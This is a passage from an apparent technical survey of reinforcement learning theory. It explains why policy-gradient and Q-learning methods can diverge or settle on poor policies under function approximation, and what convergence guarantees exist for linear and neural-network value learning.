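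The theorem assumes exact advantages in every reachable state, including those the policy almost never visits. An algorithm that works from samples has to estimate these advantages. Xiao's sample count for a related family of methods again depends on D, through a factor of D³, which is 8 million in the example with D = 200. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), two widely used deep-learning algorithms, are also based on the natural gradient, but the guarantee covers only exact tabular updates.

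Regularisation changes the objective to keep action probabilities away from zero. A log barrier does this by adding a penalty that becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, once the gradient of this objective is small enough, every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least 1/(2A). This gives a polynomial bound on the number of updates, of order S²A²D²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²), but the bound applies only to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

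The more common choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness but stays bounded. Mei and colleagues proved that, with this bonus, the gap to the optimum of the regularised objective shrinks exponentially with the number of updates. The policy at that optimum still takes inferior actions. In the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, it picks the best action only 73% of the time when the bonus weight is 0.1.

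Reducing the weight removes this bias but slows training. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, report that nobody has a polynomial guarantee for softmax with entropy. Their bound for reaching the true optimum is exponential in 1/(ε(1 − γ)³ρ_min), where ρ_min is the smallest start probability. For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ρ_min = 1/100, that expression equals a million. They obtain a polynomial bound for the final policy by replacing the softmax with a function under which probabilities fall more slowly and matching the regulariser to it. This bound still contains large powers, including a factor of at least 1/ρ_min⁵. On a grid task where only one sequence of moves reaches the reward, PPO with this change outperformed standard PPO, by a wider margin on larger grids.

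Neither kind of regularisation helps the policy learn which actions are best in a state it never visits. The entropy bonus's gradient is also multiplied by d(s), which is zero in such a state, so the action probabilities there don't change. The log barrier applies equally to all states, so it pushes the policy towards choosing actions at random in an unvisited state.

### The gradient that practical code computes

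The policy gradient theorem weights a state visit at step t by γᵗ. Most implementations, including those of PPO, omit this weight and sample uniformly from a buffer of all recent transitions. Their average update is therefore not the gradient of the discounted return, so standard theorems about gradient ascent do not directly apply to it.

In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that, for tabular policies, updates without the γᵗ weighting still converge to the optimal value. The proof assumes exact expected updates, a positive probability of starting in every non-terminal state, and either episodes that are sure to end or a continuing task in which every policy keeps returning to every state. Leaving out γᵗ changes how fast the policy learns in each state but not the sign of the advantages.

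They also derived which version is faster in the long run. If each state has a single best action, the ratio of the unweighted version's error to the correctly weighted version's error approaches the average of d_γ(s)/d₁(s) over all states, where d_γ and d₁ are the optimal policy's visit frequencies with and without discounting. For two states with discounted frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 and undiscounted frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is about 0.92, so the unweighted version ends up with about 8% less error. Swapping the two sets of frequencies gives it about 38% more.

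For general policies, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the two update directions by a constant times 1 − γ. In their experiments with small neural networks on three control tasks, the learning curves generally became more similar as γ approached 1. The unweighted version often learned faster at lower γ. Neither version updates unvisited states.

### Policies with shared parameters

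When states share parameters, training is usually guaranteed only to approach a stationary point. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) is typical. Its global convergence result assumes a log-linear policy, which is a softmax of a linear function of features. For general policies, it proves only that the gradient becomes small.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses a two-state example to show how bad a stationary point can be. The agent can go left or right. Switching sides costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right costs nothing. The policy has a single parameter, the probability of choosing "right", which is the same in both states. With γ = 0.8 and 60% of episodes starting on the left, the expected cost is 1.2 for always choosing "right" and 5.4 for always choosing "left". But if the initial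 probability of "right" is below about 0.32, gradient descent on the cost ends at "always left".

The gradient measures the effect of taking one different action and then following the old policy. From the left, a single move to the right incurs a penalty of 2, and the old policy then incurs another 2 by going back. The benefit of staying on the right appears only if the agent chooses "right" several times in a row. To fix this, DeWeese and Qu evaluate each change over k consecutive steps. The bad solution disappears at k = 3 in this example, but the gradient requires more computation as k grows.

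Sharing parameters can cause failure even when the policy class contains the best policy. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with one state, three actions and two features. Some parameter values make the probability of the best action arbitrarily close to 1, but from some initial policies gradient ascent does not converge to the best policy with any constant step size. Convergence guarantees therefore need assumptions about the features. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) prove that log-linear policies converge exponentially fast to the regularised optimum. They assume that the features can represent the policies' regularised Q-functions, up to a term that depends only on the state.

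Without such an assumption, Agarwal and colleagues bound how far a variant of natural policy gradient can fall short of any chosen comparison policy. For log-linear policies, the bound allows a loss of up to √(4A·b)/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data and updates. Here A is the number of actions, and b is the average squared error of the fitted Q-values in the states that the comparison policy visits. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and a typical error of 0.1, b is 0.01 and the possible loss is 28, out of a maximum return of 100. The algorithm may not be able to measure b, because it fits its Q-values on the states it visits itself, not those the comparison policy visits.

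## Why can learning diverge or settle on a bad policy once values are approximated?

The simplest alternative to a table is linear function approximation, which estimates each value as a weighted sum of features. Features are numbers that describe a state or a state-action pair, such as the delivery robot's battery charge or its distance from the depot. Because states share the same weights, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. This alone means the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies.

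When Q is approximated with features, the result T(Q) of a Bellman sweep is usually a function that no choice of weights can represent. Each sweep therefore needs a fitting step, which replaces T(Q) with the representable function that has the smallest average squared difference from it, weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) traces the problem to the different measures of error that the two steps control. T is guaranteed to shrink the largest error, but the fitting step is guaranteed only not to increase the weighted average error, so it can increase the largest error by more than T reduced it.

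### A weight that grows without limit

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a two-state example of this. A single weight w determines both estimated values, which are w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is 0, and setting w = 0 represents these values exactly.

A linear method changes each weight by the step size times the error times the feature. If all updates take place at the first state, where the feature is 1 and the target is γ · 2w, each one gives

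w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w has grown about 2,200-fold. Raising the first state's estimate by 1 also raises its target by 1.8, so each update widens the gap between them. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar two-state case in which the weight grows exponentially even though the true values are zero and easy to represent.

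Now suppose that the episode ends after the second state and that the agent also learns there. The target is 0, the estimate is 2w and the feature is 2, so the update is w ← w − 4αw, which multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that learns from complete episodes updates once at each state, so each episode multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, and w goes to zero. With small step sizes, w grows only if more than five sixths of the updates are at the first state. Episodes that start in the first state visit both states equally often, so they never produce this imbalance, but a log or replay buffer with a different mix of states could.

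### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto gave the name "deadly triad" to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, meaning data whose distribution differs from that of the policy being evaluated. The two-state example has all three, and removing any one of them stops the growth:

- With a table instead of a shared weight, the first state's estimate moves to 0.9 times the second's and stays there.
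- Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, which is 0, so each update multiplies w by 1 − α.
- With data from complete episodes, the updates at the second state outweigh those at the first.

Rawat's general rule is that any two of the ingredients are safe together, but learning can diverge when all three are present. This would explain the early success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used approximation and bootstrapping but learned from games played by its current policy. But the rule has exceptions, such as an example of diverging on-policy training cited in *Learning to Play* (2026). DQN has all three ingredients, since its replay buffer contains older policies' actions and random exploratory moves. Wang and Ueda showed in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Learning Algorithm* (2022) that DQN can diverge in realistic settings.

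Adding features does not necessarily prevent divergence. In Leemon Baird's well-known 1995 counterexample, Q-learning diverges on a task with seven states and two actions. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri point out that their version has 14 independent features, as many as there are state-action pairs, so the weights can represent every possible table of action values. But because the features overlap, updating the value of one pair also changes the values of others.

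### Why the policy's own data restore convergence

For a fixed policy π and linear features, on-policy data repair the contraction argument. Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time that π spends in state s, and measure the error of a value function by its root mean square, weighting each state by d(s). One sweep of the Bellman equation for π, followed by the fit, acts on this error as follows:

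1. Each state's new error is an average of the old errors over its possible next states. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. In the long run, next states occur with the same frequencies d as the states themselves, so this step cannot increase the weighted error.
2. Discounting multiplies the error by γ.
3. The fit uses the same weights d, so it cannot move two functions further apart.

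Both operations now use the same measure of error, so the combined sweep is a contraction. With off-policy data, the argument fails at step 1. When only the first state is updated in the two-state example, the next state is always the second, which has no weight in the fit.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that temporal-difference (TD) learning, which replaces the sweep with bootstrapped updates from single transitions, also converges on such data. The weighted error of its limit can be up to 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the features allow, or about 7 times when γ = 0.99. Because the weighted error is an average, it can also stay small while the estimate for a rare state is far off.

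This theorem covers only evaluating a fixed policy. In Q-learning, the target contains a maximum over actions, and the greedy policy can change whenever the weights do.

### Three runs from the same start

Divergence is easy to notice because the estimates become absurdly large, but *Does DQN Learn?* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2026) examines failures in which the estimates stay bounded. The article grew out of their *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (2022), whose theory left out the replay buffer and the target network. The later version includes both, with an idealised replay buffer.

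Gopalan and Thoppe tested DQN on a task with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. They replaced the neural network with a linear function. The agent took a random action 5% of the time, and training used a replay buffer of 10 transitions and shrinking step sizes. The first of the function's two features is Q*, so the weights (1, 0) represent Q* exactly. They started three runs from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, one to a worse policy, and one kept switching between two bad policies.

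The task has only four deterministic policies, and their values follow from the published transition probabilities and rewards:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.58 | One run converges to this policy, which is optimal |
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 | One run converges to this policy |
| 1 | 1 | −1.34 | One run keeps switching between this policy and the next |
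| 1 | 2 | −2.38 | See the row above |

Two of the three runs therefore ended with much worse policies than they started with, and one of them was alternating between the two worst policies available.

### Regions with a constant greedy policy

To explain this, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the plane of possible weights into regions in which the greedy policy stays the same. This task has four regions, one for each policy. Within a region, the agent's behaviour and the long-run mix of data are fixed, and the maximum in the target always selects the same actions. The average update is therefore a linear function of the weights, and in this task it moves them towards a single point, which they call the region's landmark. The policy changes abruptly at the boundary between two regions, and so does the direction of the average update.

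If a landmark lies inside its own region, training can settle there. This is true of both the optimal policy, whose landmark is (1, 0), and the policy that always takes action 2, whose landmark is at about (0.23, −0.59). With the second set of weights, the estimates for state 2 are −0.56 for action 1 and 0.46 for action 2, so the greedy policy takes action 2. But the true values under that policy are −0.11 and −0.55, so action 1 is better. The estimates rank the actions wrongly because action 1 in state 2 makes up only 1.7% of the data, and the fit is less accurate there in exchange for being more accurate elsewhere. More data from the same policy would have the same proportions and lead to the same fit. If the values were stored in a table instead, each estimate would approach its true value, and the agent would switch to action 1.

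Each of the two worst policies pulls the weights toward a landmark in the other policy's region, so when the weights cross the boundary, the pull reverses and sends them back. As the step sizes shrink in this run, the weights converge to a point on the boundary, but the policy does not converge because the greedy action in state 2 keeps changing.

Gopalan and Thoppe proved that, under standard conditions on the step sizes and features, the weights in linear Q-learning and linear SARSA with ε-greedy exploration either grow without bound or approach a limit set of the piecewise linear motion. The length of the replay buffer, the refresh rate of the target network and the exact step sizes do not affect which limits are possible, but they may affect which one a run reaches. When values are stored in a table, the only possible limit is Q*. In a second two-state task, whose features cannot represent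 Q*, training reliably ends at the worst of the four policies.

In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) found a related problem with a smoother exploration rule, under which action probabilities change gradually with the weights. Their features also include Q*, but the equation the algorithm is meant to solve has two solutions, and one of them gives the wrong action in one of the two states. They chose a starting point from which 500 runs split roughly equally between the two solutions. In this task, choosing actions completely at random during training removes the bad solution. In another example, with only one feature, random training can leave the equation with no solution. They recommend running the algorithm several times, estimating how well each resulting policy performs and keeping the best.

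Both experiments use tiny tasks built or chosen to show the problem, so they do not indicate how often it occurs in practice. However, rapid policy changes are common in large networks. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues observed in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a few DQN updates on Atari games change the greedy action in a large fraction of states. These changes may have a different cause from the switching in the two-state task.

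### Guarantees for linear Q-learning and their price

One approach is to restrict the policy that collects the data. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear Q-learning converges with probability 1 under a fixed behaviour policy if the features of the actions it takes are large enough compared with those of the greedy actions. This condition must hold for every setting of the weights. If all actions have features of the same length, it requires γ to be below 1/√2 (about 0.71), an effective horizon of less than four steps. They concede that practical tasks will seldom meet the condition.

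Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, need much weaker assumptions but prove less. They leave the Q-learning update unchanged and let the behaviour policy depend on the current weights. The agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows a softmax of the estimates, rescaled so that the action probabilities do not become ever more extreme as the weights grow. If ε is small enough and the softmax sharp enough, large weights produce nearly greedy behaviour. The data are then close to on-policy, and the updates shrink the weights. Building on earlier work by Meyn, they showed how fast the average squared size of the weights falls to within a fixed bound. Their theorem does not imply that the weights settle or that the greedy policy is good. All three of Gopalan and Thoppe's runs also stayed bounded.

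Baird instead proposed changing the update to gradient descent on the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. This converges, but Rawat notes that it reaches a different solution from ordinary Q-learning. Mehta and Meyn found that this objective has two local minima in their two-state task, so the method can also end at the wrong one.

Regularisation pulls the weights towards zero. In the example with values w and 2w, subtracting αλw at each update changes the growth factor to 1 + α(2γ − 1 − λ), so with γ = 0.9, w shrinks if λ is above 0.8. But the same pull distorts estimates that were correct without it. In the earlier one-state task, where every reward is 1 and the true value is 10 for the same γ, the estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.9 + 0.8), or about 1.1, when λ is 0.8. That would be the correct value for γ = 0.1.

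*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) combines this kind of regularisation with a target network and proves convergence to a regularised solution. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri object that such methods in effect solve a task with a much smaller discount factor, and that they do not reach the optimal values, Q*, even when values are stored in a table instead of approximated.

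Their own method keeps the discount factor and combines a target network with truncation. A target network alone does not always prevent divergence. In the two-state example, the first state's estimate moves towards 1.8 times the frozen copy of w, so every refresh multiplies w by 1.8. A target network does prevent divergence in Baird's example, but Chen, Clarke and Maguluri give another task, with two states and two actions, in which each refresh replaces the weight θ with 1 + 1.08θ when γ = 0.9 and θ is positive.

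Truncation limits the estimates in the target to the range that true values can have. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, no value can exceed 10. In the example with w and 2w, a positive w then levels off at 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of growing forever. The true value is still 0, so truncation has limited the error without removing it. The theorem excludes this case because it requires the behaviour policy to try every action in every state. Under that condition, the expected largest error falls to at most

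E / (1 − γ)

plus terms that become arbitrarily small with enough data and small enough steps. Here E is the largest error that the fit and truncation can introduce after a single Bellman update, taken over all state-action pairs and all functions within the range that the features can represent. With γ = 0.99 and E = 0.1, the remaining error can be 10, when the largest possible return is 100. A single state-action pair that the features represent badly is enough to make E large.

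Restricting the approximation itself can also prevent divergence. If both states in the two-state example had the estimate w, each update at the first state would multiply w by 1 + α(γ − 1) = 0.99, and w would go to zero. The example diverges because of the factor of 2, which enlarges every change in the weight. If each estimate is instead a weighted average of stored values, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the fit cannot enlarge the largest error, and the original contraction still holds.

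*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends this idea to learning from a single stream of experience. The method converges to a unique solution, whose distance from Q* depends on how well this restricted kind of function can represent Q*. The result applies, for example, to a pretrained neural network when learning changes only the output layer. Networks in which all layers are trained need separate theorems.

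## What has been proved for neural networks?

Training all of a network's layers changes its features, so the linear theorems do not apply directly. Most proofs for neural networks therefore analyse a simplified form of training. Others leave out training and address only whether a network of reasonable size can represent Q*.

### Networks that could represent Q*

A table that distinguishes 10 values of each of a state's 20 coordinates needs 10²⁰ rows, and doubling the number of coordinates squares that figure. Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, proved that neural networks can avoid this exponential growth in tasks with finitely many actions. If states have d coordinates, some network with at most c·dᶜ·ε⁻ᶜ parameters approximates Q* with an error of at most ε, where the constant c depends on neither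 d nor ε. Doubling d therefore multiplies the bound by only 2ᶜ.

The theorem requires that networks of moderate size can approximate the rewards and transitions. It also requires that when two states undergo the same action and the same random disturbance, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most η, where γη is below 1 and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the distance can grow by about 1% per step.

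The error is a root mean square over a chosen distribution of states, so it can still be large in rare states. The theorem also provides no way to find the network. The proof builds it from networks for the rewards and transitions. A learning agent does not have those networks, and training on samples may produce quite different weights.

Qi (2026), in *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, studied which functions a network has to represent when the state moves continuously under random noise. The maximum over actions in the Bellman update creates kinks, and averaging over the noise smooths them out. Qi proved that the updated values are smooth in the state and that a small change in the action changes them at most proportionally. The values therefore lie in a Hölder space, a class of functions with a given degree of smoothness, which Qi used to bound the size of a network that can represent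 them. The bound grows as the time step shrinks, because less noise acts within each step. The analysis assumes known dynamics and noise in every direction, and Qi states that it is not a convergence theorem for Q-learning from samples.

### Value learning as a series of regressions

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, replaced DQN with a simpler algorithm, neural fitted Q-iteration, which repeats three steps:

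1. Freeze the current network and call its estimates Qₖ.
2. Draw n independent transitions from a fixed distribution and compute the target r + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′) for each.
3. Among all networks of a given form, choose the one with the smallest average squared difference from the targets. Its estimates are Qₖ₊₁.

For each state and action, the average target is T(Qₖ), the result of an exact Bellman update. Step 3 is therefore an ordinary regression problem, and the algorithm is value iteration with a regression error in every round. The final policy can be suboptimal because the networks cannot represent the right function, or because there were too few samples or too few rounds. A larger network can approximate the right function more closely but tends to need more samples.

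Let e be the largest root-mean-square regression error in any round, and R the largest absolute reward. The average loss of the greedy policy after K rounds is then at most

C φ e / (1 − γ)² + 4 γᴷ⁺¹ R / (1 − γ)²

where C is a constant and φ measures how well the data cover the task. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the second term falls below 1 after about 1,050 rounds. More rounds do not reduce the first term, in which the factor 1/(1 − γ)² multiplies the regression error by 10,000.

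In practice, DQN takes a limited number of gradient steps between refreshes of the target network. It does not find the best fit, and finding it is a hard nonconvex problem. Its data come from a buffer whose contents change with the policy, and successive transitions are statistically dependent. Fan and colleagues also assume networks in which most weights are zero.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 theorem by Zhang and others that is closer to practice because it covers stochastic gradient steps and a replay buffer. If the network class contains the true Q-function, the largest error over all states and actions shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the buffer, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a buffer 100 times as large.

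### Realisability, closure and coverage

Theorems of this kind rely on some combination of three assumptions. Realisability means that some network in the class represents Q*. Closure, or Bellman completeness, means that a Bellman update of any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class, at least approximately. Coverage means that the data include every region the policies in question could lead to.

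A class can be realisable without being closed. In the earlier two-state example with estimates w and 2w, the class is realisable because w = 0 gives the true values. But if the episode ends after the second state and γ = 0.9, one Bellman update turns w and 2w into 1.8w and 0, which no single weight can represent unless w = 0. A class containing only the zero function would be closed here, so enlarging a class can destroy closure, although it cannot destroy realisability.

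Checking realisability directly requires knowing Q*. Closure is also hard to check, because the training loss includes the randomness of the targets, so a high loss doesn't prove that the fit is bad. In the delivery robot's case, the correct estimate for the short route is 0, but its average squared error is about a million, because one trip in 10,000 returns −99,990. A simulator that can replay the same state and action many times allows a better check, because averaging the targets removes most of the noise. However, this checks only the state-action pairs that someone chooses to test.

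The coverage constant φ usually has to account for every sequence of policies that training might produce. This is more demanding than the mismatch coefficient for policy gradients, which involves only the optimal policy. A designer who can start a simulator in any state can arrange good coverage. Coverage cannot be verified from a fixed log alone, because the log may be missing the states that matter.

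### Data that depend on each other

*Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) extends Fan and colleagues' analysis to dependent samples. The data are assumed to be τ-mixing, meaning that the past becomes less useful for predicting the future the further ahead one looks. τ(k) measures how much knowing the past changes the expected value of a quantity k steps later. Formally, it is the average, over possible pasts, of the largest such change among all functions with slope at most 1. The theorem requires τ(k) to shrink exponentially with k.

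The price is a slower rate. Let s be the smoothness of the Bellman targets and d their intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of state coordinates. Apart from logarithms, the error bounds shrink as follows:

- n^(−s/(2s + d)) with independent data;
- n^(−s/(2s + 2d)) with τ-mixing data.

For s = 2 and d = 4, the exponents are −1/4 and −1/6. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data if the samples are independent and 64 times as much if they are τ-mixing. Both rates are upper bounds, so actual training may not slow down by this much.

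The theorem also requires a different way of sampling from the buffer. DQN normally draws transitions uniformly with replacement, so the same transition can appear twice in a minibatch, and the two copies are completely dependent. Halgryn and colleagues require samples without duplicates, in their original order, so two samples five places apart in the minibatch come from moments at least five steps apart. Drawing contiguous blocks satisfies this, as does drawing without replacement and then sorting.

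They measured an approximate version of τ on three standard tasks. Successive states were clearly dependent on each other in all three. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the dependence faded too slowly to look clearly exponential. In minibatches from their block sampler, the dependence faded roughly exponentially on every task.

The theorem still assumes that a fixed policy collects the data and that each round finds the best-fitting network. The right network size depends on s and d, which are unknown. The theorem also requires the noise in the targets to have the same distribution for every state and action. The delivery robot violates this condition because the long route always returns 9, while the short route occasionally returns a huge loss.

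### Deep V-learning and the action gap

Some robot-navigation systems train a network to estimate only V and use a predictive model to choose actions. They score each action by adding its predicted reward to γ times the estimated value of the predicted next state. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses this method for episodes of at most H steps, with the number of remaining steps included in the state.

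The training target is r + γV(s′) for the action that the agent took, so random exploration lowers the learned values, as it does in SARSA, and more data does not remove this bias. Kolomeytsev divides the error of each update into six parts:

- fitting, the network's distance from the average of its targets;
- transition reuse, the effect of replaying old outcomes instead of drawing new ones;
- target construction, the error from outdated targets or from predicted next states;
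- replay, the difference between the actions in the buffer and those of the current policy;
- action selection, the loss from imprecise scores and from changes in the network between refreshes;
- exploration, the bias from random actions.

A weighted sum of these errors bounds the expected loss of the policy. The sum includes errors from only the H − 1 most recent updates, because the value with h steps left depends only on values with fewer steps left. After H − 1 updates, the bound no longer depends on the initial network.

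The result for action selection uses the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. If every score is accurate to within Λ, the agent can pick the wrong action only where the gap is at most 2Λ, and it then loses at most 2Λ. If the share of states with a gap below t is also proportional to t^α, the average loss is of order Λ^(1+α), because a loss of order Λ occurs in a share of states of order Λ^α. With Λ = 0.1 and α = 1, this bound is 0.01, compared with 0.1 without the assumption about gaps, ignoring constants. For root-mean-square errors, the exponent is 1 + α/2. Kolomeytsev constructed one-step examples in which these exponents cannot be improved.

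The unconditional convergence result applies to an idealised procedure that resets a simulator to states from a chosen distribution, uses each outcome once, finds a nearly best-fitting network and computes action scores exactly. Its expected loss goes to zero with enough data, large enough networks and fading exploration. For training with a replay buffer and stochastic gradient steps, the theorem is conditional, and the policy's loss goes to zero if all six errors do. Nobody has proved that these errors go to zero in general, and an imperfect predictive model can leave a permanent loss.

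Resets also make the coverage assumption easier to satisfy. If a fraction κ of the training states come from a reset distribution with good coverage, the squared coverage constant is at most 1/κ times the bound for resets alone, or 10 times that bound with 10% resets. The reset distribution must still include every state that some policy can reach, at every stage of the episode.

### Very wide networks

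*Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the network's training instead of assuming a perfect fit. Its main theorem covers TD learning for a fixed policy, using a network with one hidden layer of m units. The output is a sum over the units divided by √m. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights and keeps them within distance B of their initial values.

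If B = 10 and m = 10,000, the root-mean-square change per unit is at most 10/√10,000 = 0.1, while each unit's initial weight vector has a length of about 1. Most units therefore stay active for the same inputs, so the output is nearly a linear function of the weights, with features that are determined by the random initial weights and hardly change. The contraction argument for linear TD learning then applies if the data come from the policy being evaluated.

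Cai and colleagues proved that the averaged weights approach the best solution available to this nearly linear network. After T updates, the error shrinks like 1/T if each update uses the exact average and like 1/√T if it uses samples, apart from terms that vanish as the network gets wider. The result extends to deeper networks and to correlated samples. Q-learning requires stronger conditions because the policy implied by taking the maximum over actions changes during training.

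*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks in which the agent cannot observe the whole state. The proof divides the error into three parts. Longer training reduces only one of them, the training error of the network's linear approximation. The other two are the distance between the network and that approximation, and the error of the best function the approximation can represent.

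Practical networks have finite width, and one of the main reasons to use them is that they learn features. A theorem about networks whose features barely change during training cannot explain the benefits of learning features or rule out the failures that occur when features change a lot.

### The long-run behaviour of training

An older technique treats many small updates as a smooth motion and studies where it leads. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Deep Q-Learning*, applied it to networks of ordinary width. They assume shrinking step sizes, smooth activation functions, and states and weights that stay bounded. Assuming that the weights stay bounded is a strong assumption because it rules out divergence in advance. Their main analysis has no target network or replay buffer, though they describe an extension to replay.

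They conclude that training minimises the squared Bellman error over the state-action pairs that the agent encounters in the long run. The error on other pairs can be large, which would explain why a trained agent does well in some tests and badly in others. "Minimises" may be too strong, because the update ignores the effect of the weights on the target, and Cai and colleagues point out that such updates are not the gradient of any objective. The theorem also does not guarantee a good policy, even on the data it covers.

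*Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) also uses differential equations, but for networks in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, the critic converges to the solution of the Bellman equation for the actor's policy. The result assumes finite sets of states and actions, so it does not cover tasks such as controlling a robot with continuous positions.

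### Actor-critic methods

Many proofs for actor-critic methods assume that the critic finishes learning before each policy update, or that the actor's steps are vanishingly small compared with the critic's. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a version in which the actor and critic both learn at every step, from a single unbroken stream of experience and with continuous states and actions. The objective is the average reward per step in a task that never ends.

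After T steps, the average squared length of the policy gradient is at most of order

log²T / √T + ε_app

where ε_app bounds the critic's smallest possible error for any policy. At a million steps, the first term is about 0.19 before constants. An earlier bound by Tian and others contained an additional 1/√m, which training cannot reduce for a network of fixed width m. As with other policy-gradient theorems, a small gradient does not mean that the policy is good.

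The assumptions are strict. Different critic weights must give different value functions, but swapping two hidden units can change a network's weights without changing its output. The algorithm keeps the critic near its initial weights, and the assumption can hold only if no two sets of weights in that region give the same value function. Every policy must also explore the whole state space, and its long-run behaviour must not depend on the starting state. A robot that can break down permanently violates one of these conditions. If every policy eventually breaks the robot, it stops exploring. If some policy avoids breakdowns, that policy's long-run behaviour depends on whether the robot starts out broken.

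Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a pendulum task. The squared gradient shrank in proportion to T^(−0.51), close to the predicted T^(−0.5). On six simulated robots, the best neural critics clearly outperformed a linear one, but wider networks were not always better. The simulated ant's average reward was 1,587 with 128 units per layer and 949 with 512. The theorem concerns the gradient, not the return, so it does not predict this result.

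In *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger kind of result: their own method, in which several agents cooperate without a central controller, approaches the global optimum at a rate of 1/T.

The main theorems about training differ as follows:

| Work | Algorithm analysed | Guarantee | Main difference from practice |
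|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Fitted Q-iteration | Small average policy loss | Independent data, best fit in each round |
| Halgryn and colleagues | Fitted Q-iteration with related samples | Small average policy loss, at a slower rate | Fixed data-collecting policy, best fit in each round |
| Kolomeytsev | Deep V-learning with resets | Expected policy loss goes to zero | Free choice of starting states, exact action scores |
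| Cai and colleagues | TD and Q-learning with wide networks | Best solution of a nearly linear problem | Features barely change |
| Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier | Online deep Q-learning | Low Bellman error on long-run training data | Weights stay bounded by assumption |
| Chen and colleagues | Simultaneous actor-critic | Small policy gradient | Every policy explores everywhere |

### Target networks and normalisation

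Theorems now explain some of the techniques that practitioners use to keep training stable. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) divides the error after an update into three parts: the distance from the solution for the frozen target, the distance between that solution and the final one, and sampling noise. Taking more steps between refreshes of the target reduces the first part. The second shrinks only if each refresh brings the solution for the frozen target closer to the final one. The linear examples showed that this does not always happen.

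Layer normalisation can make the target network unnecessary. For each input, it rescales a layer's outputs to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) uses a scaling that gives the resulting feature vector a length of about 1, however large the earlier weights become.

The effect is easiest to see in the final, linear layer. In the example with estimates w and 2w, stopping the growth took regularisation of strength 0.8. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the growth rate per unit of step size is at most γ²/4, or about 0.2 for γ = 0.9. Regularisation of that strength on the final layer is then enough to stop it.

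*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* extends this to the other layers. It bounds the effect of off-policy data, except for a remainder that involves only the final layer's weights, and shows that the effect of the network's nonlinearity shrinks like 1/√k in a layer of k units. The guarantee therefore requires a wide network and some regularisation. It ensures that learning is stable, not that the result is close to Q*. In the earlier one-state task, where the true value is 10, regularisation of strength 0.2 still lowers the estimate to about 3.3.

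## How good is the policy if training stops early?

Most of the guarantees so far describe the result of training after enough sweeps, samples or updates. Every real run stops earlier, while its estimates are still partly wrong. For value-based methods, how much performance is lost by stopping early depends on how badly errors in the values can make the greedy policy choose worse actions.

### From value error to policy loss

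Suppose a table V is within e of V* in every state, and the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities. In each state s, the agent takes the action a that maximizes r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Let L be the largest loss of this greedy policy compared with the optimal one, over all starting states.

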